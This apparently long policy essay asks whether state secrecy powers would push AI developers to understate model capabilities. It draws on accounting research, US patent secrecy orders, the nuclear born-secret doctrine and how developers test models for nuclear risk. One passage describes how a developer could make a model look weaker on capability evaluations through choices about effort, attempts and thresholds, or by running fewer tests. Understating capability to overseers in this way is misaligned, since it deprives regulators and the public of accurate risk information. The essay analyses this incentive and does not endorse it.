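Firms under pressure may also choose to pay. LexBlog summarizes research on American firms after *McDonnell v. United States*, a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed federal bribery law. In contrast to earlier work on corruption and cash, the researchers describe "excess cash" at vulnerable firms after the ruling. They also found limited evidence that these firms received larger subsidies for taking part in what amounts to a protection racket. A developer that fears seizure might likewise offer the government early access or shares and report its capabilities quite openly. The talks about companies voluntarily handing over equity show that this is plausible.

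The closest evidence from a country with strong courts comes from accounting. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, studied American firms while the US International Trade Commission was deciding whether imports had harmed their industries. Firms that looked unprofitable had a better case for protection. Jones examined accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands, because managers have some discretion over them. She estimated each firm's normal accruals with a model that allowed for changing economic conditions. In the year the commission completed its investigation, accruals lowered reported income more than the model predicted.

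The firms in Jones's study wanted something from the government, while a developer that fears seizure wants to be left alone, but both have an incentive to look weaker than they are. Her evidence shows that U.S. managers will act on such an incentive in their published accounts. Capability evaluations leave similar room for judgment. A developer decides how much effort to put into drawing out a model's best performance, how many attempts to allow, and what score counts as dangerous. It could make a model look weaker through several defensible choices, without making up any results.

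European cases suggest that investors limit this behaviour. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found that firms seeking protection from foreign goods sold at unfairly low prices understated their earnings less if they were raising money from investors. Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff* adds that private firms, which have no share price to protect, understated more. If AI developers behave similarly, those preparing to sell shares will understate their models' capabilities less than those that can rely on a few private backers. But understatement would be harder to detect in AI than in accounting. Jones could use a firm's past record to estimate what its accruals should have been, but a new model has no such record, so an outsider who suspects that a score is too low generally has to run the test again.

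## Patent secrecy orders

Anyone who applies for a US patent must explain the invention in enough detail for another specialist to build it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can then order the inventor to keep it secret. The Act has therefore produced 75 years of evidence about people who risk losing the right to publish or sell an invention when they describe it honestly to the state.

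The United States first used patent secrecy orders in the First World War and brought them back in 1940. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Congress made them permanent because the peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime powers, which would have released the inventions still under secrecy.

### From application to order

Patent office staff first screen new applications for possible threats to national security. A former patent commissioner put the number of staff who help administer the Act at a few dozen, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). They work from a classified list of sensitive technologies. The last fully public edition dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government released a 2009 edition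 with almost everything below the main headings blacked out, so inventors can't check in advance whether an application is likely to be flagged. Nestor doubts that so much redaction is necessary, since Britain released a similar list from 2008 nearly complete.

Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the commissioner of patents must let the defence agencies inspect a private inventor's application if the commissioner thinks publishing it "might" harm national security. If one of those agencies concludes that publication "would" do harm, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, an agency head's opinion that publication might do harm is enough to require an order.

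USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), a filing by the patent office, describes three types of secrecy order. A mild type mainly prevents unlawful exports and leaves the inventor fairly free to use the technical data. A stricter type treats the application like any other classified document, and a general order covers the remaining cases. The office usually keeps examining the application under any of these orders but stops before granting the patent.

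An inventor under an order may not publish the invention or seek a patent abroad without permission. Breaking the order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the inventor loses the patent and any claim to compensation.

Each order lasts a year, and the commissioner renews it whenever the requesting agency says the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or declared national emergency, an order continues without yearly renewal until some months after the war or emergency ends. An inventor can petition to have an order lifted, but the patent office passes the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The inventor can then appeal to the secretary of commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely, partly because inventors may never learn why an agency objected.

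### How often the government uses the power

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports the newest official counts from the patent office. The last column covers "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors whose inventions did not come from a government job or contract.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
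|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, but none applied to a private inventor. The Navy requested 168 and the Air Force 113. Unofficial figures suggest that the total in force kept rising in 2025, but more slowly. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web essay evidently updated since, gives 102 new orders and 30 rescissions, leaving 6,543 in force. These figures are consistent with the official total for 2024. A video, *Your patent sucks*, gives the same total as the essay and counts 18 new orders on private inventors.

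Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025. If the figure of 18 is right, roughly one application in 26,000 led to a private order. An inventor with no reason to expect military interest could sensibly ignore a risk that small. But the risk is much larger in a few fields. During the Second World War, the government ordered secrecy for 45 percent of the cryptography applications and 38 percent of the radar applications that eventually became patents.

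Orders also tend to last. In 2024 the government lifted fewer than one in 150 of the orders in force at the start of the year. But most orders cover inventions that the government owns or paid for, and orders on private inventions may end sooner.

The number of orders that cover AI is unknown because the official counts group orders by sponsoring agency and type of restriction, not by technology. An inventor under an order also can't describe the invention in public, so an order on an AI method could easily go unnoticed.

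### Why inventors rarely get paid

The Act provides a right to compensation for damage caused by an order and for any government use of the invention. A House committee that investigated the system in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real". Much of the difficulty in obtaining compensation comes from how the Act structures the claim.

An inventor under a secrecy order can't apply for compensation until the patent office confirms that it would otherwise have granted the patent. The claim then goes to the agency that wanted the secrecy. The agency can agree to a full settlement, or it can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave the inventor to sue for the rest. If the agency values the damage at $1 million and the inventor values it at $5 million, the inventor can receive at most $750,000 without settling or going to court. The inventor can instead wait for the patent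 and then sue, but the order may delay the patent for decades.

In court, the inventor has to prove a loss. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims asked for proof that the order had caused actual damage. Such proof is hard to find for a product that never went on sale, and the order makes it harder, because an inventor who can't show the invention to customers can't collect offers from them.

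Secrecy can also hinder a trial over compensation. Otto Halpern, a physicist, invented a way to hide objects from radar, and the government argued that hearing his claim would expose state secrets. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court let the claim proceed and accepted that the trial could be held behind closed doors. Congress had promised compensation for secret inventions, and that promise would have meant little if secrecy alone could defeat a claim. Inventors who sue on other grounds may not get the same treatment. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government used the state secrets privilege to defeat a suit over identification software, although that was an infringement suit and may not have involved a secrecy order.

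Even when inventors receive compensation, the sums can be small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists the case of Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who sued the Air Force for compensation in May 2014 and settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

The Act shows that a statutory right to payment may do little to reduce L, the loss in the decision rule for understating. An AI developer would probably have similar trouble valuing a model it had never been free to sell.

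Inventors could in theory challenge a secrecy order as unconstitutional. The Supreme Court is very suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance, and in 1971 it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called private secrecy orders "constitutionally suspect" for this reason. The government imposed 43 of them that year. Nestor argues that the case for restraint should be even weaker when the information never belonged to the government. But she accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, and thinks a successful challenge would more likely free a particular inventor than overturn the whole Act. Few inventors have brought a challenge, and procedural obstacles make it hard to get the argument before a judge.

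### The cipher and the voice scrambler

Two inventors got their orders lifted in 1978 by complaining in public. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. That spring he received a secrecy order at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The university's chancellor publicly protested that the order violated academic freedom, and the government withdrew it within about two months.

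Carl Nicolai and three partners had developed a voice scrambler, the Phasorphone, without government money. They hoped to sell it cheaply to people who wanted to talk privately by telephone or citizens' band radio. They received a secrecy order the same spring, also at the NSA's request. Nicolai took the story to the press, and the government lifted the order in October. By then the partners had lost about half a year of potential sales.

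Both cases were part of a wider dispute over civilian cryptography research, so journalists and academics were ready to take an interest. An inventor of a better radar coating could expect much less attention. It is also impossible to say how often publicity works, because inventors who complied quietly left no public account.

In 1979 the NSA's director said that if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." Because an order is useless once the information is public, the Act puts an inventor who goes to the government first in a worse position than one who publishes immediately. The 1980 House report made a similar complaint, that inventors outside the defence world had to choose between publishing without ownership protection and seeking a patent at the risk of confiscation.

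### What firms did after wartime secrecy

The best evidence on how firms respond to secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the government made more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that roughly one application in 25 received an order. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was closer to one in 5,000. Reviewers from four wartime agencies examined the applications that patent examiners passed to them, and one reviewer's recommendation was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945.

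Gross used archival records to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, excluding those from the Manhattan Project. For each firm or other patent owner, he calculated the share of its wartime applications in each field that became secret. He then compared how likely owners were to patent in that field before and after the war. All of them had patents from before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order, so he was comparing heavily affected owners with lightly affected ones.

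Owners became less likely to patent in fields where a large share of their applications had been made secret. Having all of its applications in a field made secret, rather than almost none, lowered an owner's chance of patenting there at all by 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in the early 1950s, and about 25 points in the late 1950s, long after the mass release.

The effect was concentrated among owners without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Their chance of patenting fell by 40 percentage points in 1946–50, while contractors showed no detectable fall. The estimated fall was 67 points for owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, but this estimate is less reliable than it looks because heavily affected small owners may already have been leaving these fields in the late 1930s, although that earlier decline could be statistical noise.

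Gross could observe patents but not inventions. A firm that stopped patenting radar equipment might have given up radar research, or it might have continued and kept the results secret. He leans towards the first explanation because small firms reacted more than large ones, whereas earlier research suggests that large firms are more sensitive when the choice is between patents and trade secrets. When officials discussed a peacetime version of the programme in August 1945, some feared that it would lead inventors to hide their work.

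The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from patents never reviewed for secrecy appeared in a given catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy did protect the information. Gross tracked new technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books did not jump until 1945, when the orders ended. For a government worried about foreign rivals, that protection is a benefit to weigh against the lost research.

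### What other inventors lost

A secrecy order also affects people who would have learned from the hidden invention. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied this effect under the 1951 Act, using patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret and later released. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they couldn't count citations while the order lasted.

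They looked instead at older, public patents that the secret patents had cited. Suppose a 1980 antenna patent leads to an improvement in 1986, which the government makes secret, and to others later. If the 1986 improvement would have inspired further work, the 1980 patent should attract fewer citations while that improvement is hidden. The researchers compared 505 such older patents with 1,244 others from the same technology class and years, with as many citations up to that point. They included only secrecy orders that had lasted more than three years.

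While the orders were in force, the affected patents received about 1.35 fewer citations each. The researchers call this a 41 percent reduction, relative to the average for all patents in the sample. Relative to the unaffected patents, which averaged 3.72 citations, the reduction is about 36 percent. A statistical model designed for count data gave an estimate of 29 percent. The gap did not close in the five years after the orders were lifted, which suggests that some follow-on work never happened.

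Several checks support this interpretation. Orders shorter than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, because patents then stayed unpublished for about two years anyway. There were also fewer later patents with similar text. The decline was clearest among inventors more than 500 kilometres away and was not significant among those within 100 kilometres. Distant inventors depend more on what is published, while nearby ones may share knowledge in other ways.

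De Rassenfosse and colleagues believe the decline occurred because inventors did less work, not because they hid it. If inventors had been hiding their work, the decline should have been concentrated among defence contractors, who know about secrecy orders and could avoid the patent system. But citations fell at least as much among firms without defence research contracts, and also fell in technology classes that had received no secrecy orders. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe inventions that nobody tried to patent, and that results from forced secrecy may not apply to secrecy that a firm chooses.

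The wartime study shows that firms change course after the state hides their work, and the later study supports the fifth claim in the chain, that the public ends up knowing less. Neither study captures the chill on an inventor who hears about secrecy orders and decides never to file. Surveys of such inventors might help detect this effect, which patent counts can't measure.

In 2012 the patent office asked whether it should extend secrecy orders to inventions that matter to the country's economic security. Industry and legal groups answered that this could discourage research or drive it away from the patent system. Their answers are some evidence of what companies expect, but the groups were lobbying against a rule they disliked and may have exaggerated.

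### Does an AI developer face the same trigger?

A secrecy order under the Act begins with a patent application. An inventor can avoid an order by keeping the invention as a trade secret, which means giving up the patent, but the inventor can still use the invention and license it in confidence. Another way to avoid an order is to publish before applying. US law gives inventors a year after publication to apply, and since 2013 it has treated disclosures abroad more generously. Many other countries are stricter, so an inventor who publishes first can lose the chance to get foreign patents.

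AI developers usually lose little by not seeking patents. A model's ability to find software flaws emerges from training, and the developer protects it by keeping the weights and training methods private. A patent would cover a method, not the fact that a model can do something dangerous, and the developer would have to disclose the method to rivals in the application. Developers do patent some techniques. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, but it also described the design in a public paper in 2017.

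System cards, press releases and briefings to officials do not go through the patent office either, so a developer that publicly warns about a model's skill at cyberattacks gives the government no opportunity to use the Act. The Act might discourage a developer from seeking a patent on a new attack method, but it poses almost no direct threat to honest warnings about AI because it gives developers no reason to understate a capability in a system card.

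The Act is more useful as an illustration of what could happen if Congress attached similar powers to confidential reports about AI. A developer that showed officials a model before release would be like an inventor who files for a patent before publishing. It would have told the government, the only party able to silence it, before the information was public. A developer that feared this could publish its results before briefing the government, but that might also inform attackers before anyone had repaired the flaws.

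An AI developer would find it harder to avoid reporting a dangerous capability than an inventor does to avoid filing a patent. A manufacturer can use a secret process in its own factory for decades and sell only the product. A frontier developer earns most of its money by letting outsiders use the model, and those users will discover many of its abilities. If reporting were compulsory, the developer couldn't decline to file, and the safest way to limit what it had to report would be to run fewer tests.

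The wartime results roughly indicate which developers would react most. Small owners without government contracts pulled back the most, while frontier developers are large and several have sold to the Pentagon, which suggests a weaker response. But Gross also found a stronger reaction among owners whose pre-war patents were all in one field. In the early 1950s, heavy exposure to secrecy lowered their chance of patenting anything by 85 percentage points, compared with 37 points for more diversified owners. Google would still have its search business if it lost the freedom to sell a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to fall back on.

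## Nuclear information that is secret from birth

Under American law, information about nuclear weapons and certain nuclear materials is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from library books. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. A patent secrecy order, by contrast, takes effect only after an inventor has filed an application and an official has decided to keep it secret. The doctrine grew out of a wartime project that began with scientists warning their governments. One of the first scientists to give a warning soon lost control of his own work.

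### Szilard's warnings

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, realized that if an atom gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply and could release enormous energy. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on this chain reaction, including the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction. He did not know which element would work, because nobody discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, until the end of 1938.

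Szilard wanted the patent to control the idea, not to make money from it. British law let the armed forces keep a patent secret if the inventor handed it over, so he offered his for nothing. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned him down in October 1935 and the Admiralty accepted in February 1936. Neither department started a research programme. Szilard nearly gave up too, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned of fission and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

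By then Szilard was in New York, trying to persuade other physicists not to publish experiments on whether fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who was doing such experiments at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered it cautious to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would work. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in March and April 1939, and the attempt to prevent publication failed. That April, the German chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant told Germany's War Office that nuclear physics would probably yield an explosive far stronger than any existing one, and the German army took up the research.

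A voluntary halt to publication took hold in 1940, when American journal editors began sending papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones. This kept the details from foreign readers but did not hide the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, inferred that the United States was building a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

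Szilard's most famous warning was a letter to President Roosevelt, which he helped draft in the summer of 1939 and Albert Einstein signed. According to *Einstein–Szilard letter*, Szilard gave it to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, on 15 August, but the German invasion of Poland delayed Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt. The letter asked for a permanent link between the government and the physicists, and help with money and uranium. Roosevelt set up a committee, which met on 21 October with Szilard present. OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, describes the support that followed as limited; the first grant was $6,000.

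The Army took over the project in 1942. Szilard kept working on it in Chicago, but General Leslie Groves, who ran it, distrusted him and put him under surveillance. Groves also tried to have him interned as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused.

They also fought over patents. WVIA (2008), a public broadcaster, reports that officials feared scientists would use patents to control how the government used their inventions. The historian Alex Wellerstein told WVIA that the government was trying to get a patent monopoly on a whole new industry. Szilard had filed for a patent on chain reactions before the government began work on the bomb, and he wanted compensation for it. An exhibit by UC San Diego, which holds his papers, records that the project ended his employment until the two sides settled the patent dispute. He signed the patents over in 1943 for about $15,400, and later claimed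 that officials had pressured him. In August 1956 the government was still holding one of his applications, titled "Chain Reactions", which the patent office was ready to grant once the government declassified it.

In July 1945 Szilard organized a petition to the president against using the bomb on Japan. It drew 155 signatures. When he tried to publish the petition after the war, the Army told him it was classified.

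### Did the warning cause the takeover?

Szilard's experience is much weaker evidence than it looks that warning a government invites it to take over, because nearly three years passed between Einstein's letter and the Army's takeover, and for much of that time the government did little. Physicists in 1939 expected a chain reaction to need tons of uranium. Seven months after the letter, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that less than 10 kilograms would be enough, which meant that an aircraft could carry a bomb. A British report in 1941 persuaded American officials that they could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and Japan then attacked Pearl Harbor.

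If Szilard had stayed silent, Washington would probably have learned the same thing from London by 1941. Physicists in Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union warned their own governments within about three years of each other. The bomb also required about $2 billion worth of factories, which no university or company would have built alone. In the decision rule, the difference between pH and pL was therefore small, so silence would have done little to protect Szilard's control over his work.

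He also wanted the state to act, and feared a German bomb more than he feared the US Army. He lost influence over how the government used the result, and resented that. A frontier developer may have more to lose, because it already owns the finished model and the computers that run it. It may also be the only party that knows what its newest model can do.

### What the Atomic Energy Acts cover

The first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, transferred the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb programme, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, calls the Act the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting information. It kept the project's rigid controls, under which all atomic information had been "born classified". Quist says that officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until the end of the war, when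 they began to consider what they could release.

A second act in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. It does not mention who produced the data, so a student who works out a bomb design is in the same position as a government physicist who arrives at the same one. Most other information becomes secret only when an official decides that disclosing it would do harm, whereas Restricted Data is secret until an official decides that publishing it would be safe.

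It is debatable whether Congress meant to cover private citizens. In 1946 the government had a monopoly on producing nuclear materials, and nearly everyone with important nuclear knowledge had worked for the government. The question was still being debated in 1980, when the House Committee on Government Operations examined Restricted Data in a report that also covered patent secrecy and included a long historical paper on the "born-classified" concept.

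The Department of Energy, which inherited these powers, can declassify data if publication would pose no undue risk to national defence. For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, it needs the Defense Department's agreement. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which, despite its name, is still classified. Under the U.S. Code, they can now move weapon-design information back.

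Anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who discloses it without that intent, but with reason to believe it will have that effect, faces up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to stop publication in advance.

### KMS Fusion

In 1968 the commission asked Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, to attend a conference on fusion energy in the Soviet Union. Fusion joins light atoms and releases energy, as in the sun or a hydrogen bomb. Scienceline reports that he came back excited. He thought lasers could squeeze small pellets of fuel until the atoms inside fused, and he took the idea to KMS Industries, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, led by Keeve "Kip" Siegel.

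Compressing a pellet of fusion fuel involves some of the same physics as designing a hydrogen bomb, and the commission's own weapons laboratories were secretly working on laser fusion too. KMS therefore needed the approval of an agency that was also its competitor. The summary of *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, an oral history by Wellerstein (2008), lists problems over Brueckner's security clearance among the subjects discussed. The commission eventually let the company continue at its own expense, under government secrecy rules.

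The rules were unsettled. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-28* (1969) treated classified information about a laser as Restricted Data only if the device contained special nuclear material, or if the information disclosed a use in making such material, producing energy from it, or designing weapons. An ordinary laser company could conclude that it was safe, but the bulletin was less useful to a company whose whole business lay near the boundary. In May 1971 the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote to the Commission that opinions at Livermore and elsewhere differed widely on how to classify laser fusion.

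KMS set up a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, that year. According to the congressional audit office (GAO, 1978), on 1 May 1974 the subsidiary produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, ahead of the government's laboratories. The neutrons were evidence that fuel had fused. The company then began sending the commission funding proposals. Siegel collapsed while testifying to Congress in March 1975 and died the next day. *The Hottest Story Ever Told?*, an admiring opinion piece in the New York Sun, says the government had classified his patent applications while he was desperately trying to raise money.

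By 1976 KMS Fusion was working under government contracts to run a laser and make fuel pellets. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) concluded that the company had fully met its obligations and contributed uniquely to making the pellets. The government controlled what KMS could publish and then became its main source of money, but it never seized the company.

It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to that outcome. A company that can't show investors its best results will have trouble raising money, but laser fusion was also a very long way from producing electricity, and private investors might have given up on it anyway. Accounts of the affair also conflict. A former head of classification at the Energy Department told the Federation of American Scientists that Wikipedia's version was "inaccurate in many ways".

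The government kept important parts of its laser fusion research secret for another two decades. In December 1993 it decided to declassify some of them. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that this gave researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere a more detailed look at the American results.

### The Progressive

In 1979 the government used the doctrine against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons protected officials from debate more than it protected the country. The Progressive, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article and asked the Energy Department to check material from it for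 accuracy.

The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

The magazine argued that the First Amendment protects what a citizen works out from public information. It also argued that the article could not cause the immediate harm the Supreme Court had required in the Pentagon Papers case, because an industrial state needs years to build a hydrogen bomb. The government answered that Congress had specifically authorized injunctions for Restricted Data, whereas no statute had supported it in the Pentagon Papers case. In a brief quoted in a New York Law Journal column, the government wrote that being born classified "is not so surprising" given that Congress was creating a monopoly.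 It had argued in an earlier brief that the information would be Restricted Data even if it was Morland's original work.

Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech for a time, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. That reasoning favours the government whenever the imagined disaster is large enough, however unlikely. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to an AI developer's own statement that its model might cause a catastrophe.

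The case ended before a higher court could rule on it. Supporters of the magazine found reports with similar information on the open shelves of a government library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, then described much of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day because it had no secret left to protect, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

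So no appeals court has decided whether the government can classify a private citizen's own ideas. The episode also repeats a pattern from the patent system. The magazine that showed the government its article in advance spent six months under a court order, while the newspaper that printed Hansen's letter without notice was not punished.

### SILEX

The third case was much less hostile. In 1992 Australian scientists developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use, so it falls within the second category of Restricted Data. An efficient laser plant might also be small and hard to detect, which made the method a proliferation risk.

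The inventors wanted to sell the technology in the United States. According to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, the company's account, the US and Australian governments signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 to make this possible. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* that parts of the process were "Privately Generated Restricted Data".

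Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) described this as the first such use of the Atomic Energy Act in more than twenty years, and a highly unusual infringement of free speech. But the process was not adversarial, and secrecy probably suited the company in some ways because it also kept the method from competitors. The company could still do business after losing its freedom to publish. FAS reported that an American licensee, led by General Electric and Hitachi, later received a federal licence for an enrichment plant in North Carolina. In 2016 the licensee agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Energy Department as raw material for another plant.

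FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls SILEX "the rarest of birds in U.S. classification policy", but it isn't the only private case. KMS was another, and a director of classification at the Energy Department recalled at least one more, which, like SILEX, involved lasers and uranium.

The Department of Energy formally classified SILEX nine years after its invention, which is odd if the information was secret from birth. A formal decision was needed partly because private inventors can't see the classified guides that define what is secret, so somebody has to tell them. A 1998 regulation requires the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally whether to classify private information. This makes arbitrary use of the power less likely, but it also means the state can act only on private work it knows about. An inventor who stays quiet may be breaking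 the law and still attract less official attention than one who asks for advice.

### Testing what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons

An AI developer can produce information covered by the doctrine just by testing its own model. Suppose a tester asks a model how to shape a component of a nuclear bomb. The doctrine doesn't cover a wrong answer, but a correct one is data about weapon design, which is Restricted Data unless the government has already declassified it. The tester can't tell whether the answer is correct without help from someone who knows the real design. A list of questions with correct answers would be even more sensitive, because an outsider could use it to tell which of a model's plausible statements are true.

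*10 C.F.R. Subpart B* applies the rules on Restricted Data to any person who "might generate" it, as well as to people with authorized access. Under the government's argument against Morland, a model's answer could be Restricted Data even if the model had pieced it together from public text. No court has considered whether a model's output counts, or whether the doctrine could extend to the weights of a model that reliably gives such answers.

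Developers have dealt with this by leaving the sensitive tests to the government. Anthropic stated in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it did not run its own evaluations of nuclear and radiological risk and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The agency gave Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024 using unclassified questions. It acknowledged in the system card that this limited its conclusions about some steps in making a weapon, and that a full assessment would require working with the Energy Department.

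AI companies and the government can do some work together without sharing secrets. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with the NNSA to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The agency drew up a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations, some dangerous and some innocent, and tested the filter on them. In preliminary tests the filter sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly.

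This arrangement keeps the state well informed but not the public. Readers of a system card can't check the result or infer much from its absence. Silence about cyberattacks might suggest that a developer has something to hide, but the law gives every developer the same innocent reason to say nothing about nuclear weapons.

The missing results are therefore a poor measure of how much disclosure was discouraged, because they reflect a legal duty of secrecy and not necessarily any fear of seizure. They do show that disclosure to the state and disclosure to the public can diverge, with one increasing while the other decreases.

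### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had talked about treating AI research like nuclear physics. He made the claim on a podcast with his business partner Ben Horowitz, where they explained why they were endorsing Donald Trump. Fortune (2024) reports that the two had told the administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning kinds of mathematics. According to Andreessen, who called his account of the reply "verbatim", the officials said that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that the government could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

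Andreessen did not say who made the remark. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a passage from the same podcast that lists Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, among the officials the two investors had met. Neither is on record as having made the remark. Nobody has published a recording, transcript or notes of the meeting, so the evidence is the word of a participant who was campaigning against the administration. Horowitz was also on the podcast, which slightly supports the account.

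In December 2024 Andreessen went further in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, an interview with The Free Press, an outlet in which he was a small investor. He claimed that officials had advised against funding AI start-ups because the government intended to limit the field to a few large companies under its control. According to TechCrunch, Sam Altman denied that there was such a plan, but he did not address the remark about classifying mathematics. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported that David Sacks repeated the story in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and added that Anthropic had since hired the officials responsible. His endorsement shows that the claim still had political force, but it is not independent evidence, because he had not served in the Biden administration.

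The administration's 2023 order on AI required reports from large developers but did not classify their research. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended against restricting models whose weights anyone can download, but said the government should monitor them for new dangers. Officials also publicly distinguished AI from nuclear technology. Days before leaving office, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI, unlike atomic weapons, was being developed outside government and the security clearance system. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, makes the same contrast in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, calling AI perhaps the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost entirely from the private sector.

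An official might still have made the remark, offering nuclear secrecy as an example of what governments can do, and Andreessen might have heard a threat. The history in the remark is wrong in any case, because nuclear research continued after the United States classified it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and foreign laboratories pursued laser fusion while the American work was secret.

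Andreessen's reaction is evidence about the third claim in the chain, that people in the industry foresee state action. He treated classification as a real possibility and responded by backing a candidate who promised to repeal Biden's order. He did not respond by hiding anything, but as an investor he had no capability evaluations to hide.

### Could officials classify AI research under present law?

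An official could not use the Atomic Energy Act to make secret a new general training method that a developer had invented with its own money, because the method is not data about nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy. Lasers had many uses, and in the 1969 bulletin on them the commission claimed only the information that connected them to nuclear uses. By the same reasoning, the Act could cover a model's correct description of a nuclear bomb, or a method for training a model to design one, but not a general method that improves the model's physics along with its other abilities. The Act could not cover a model's skill at cyberattacks or biology.

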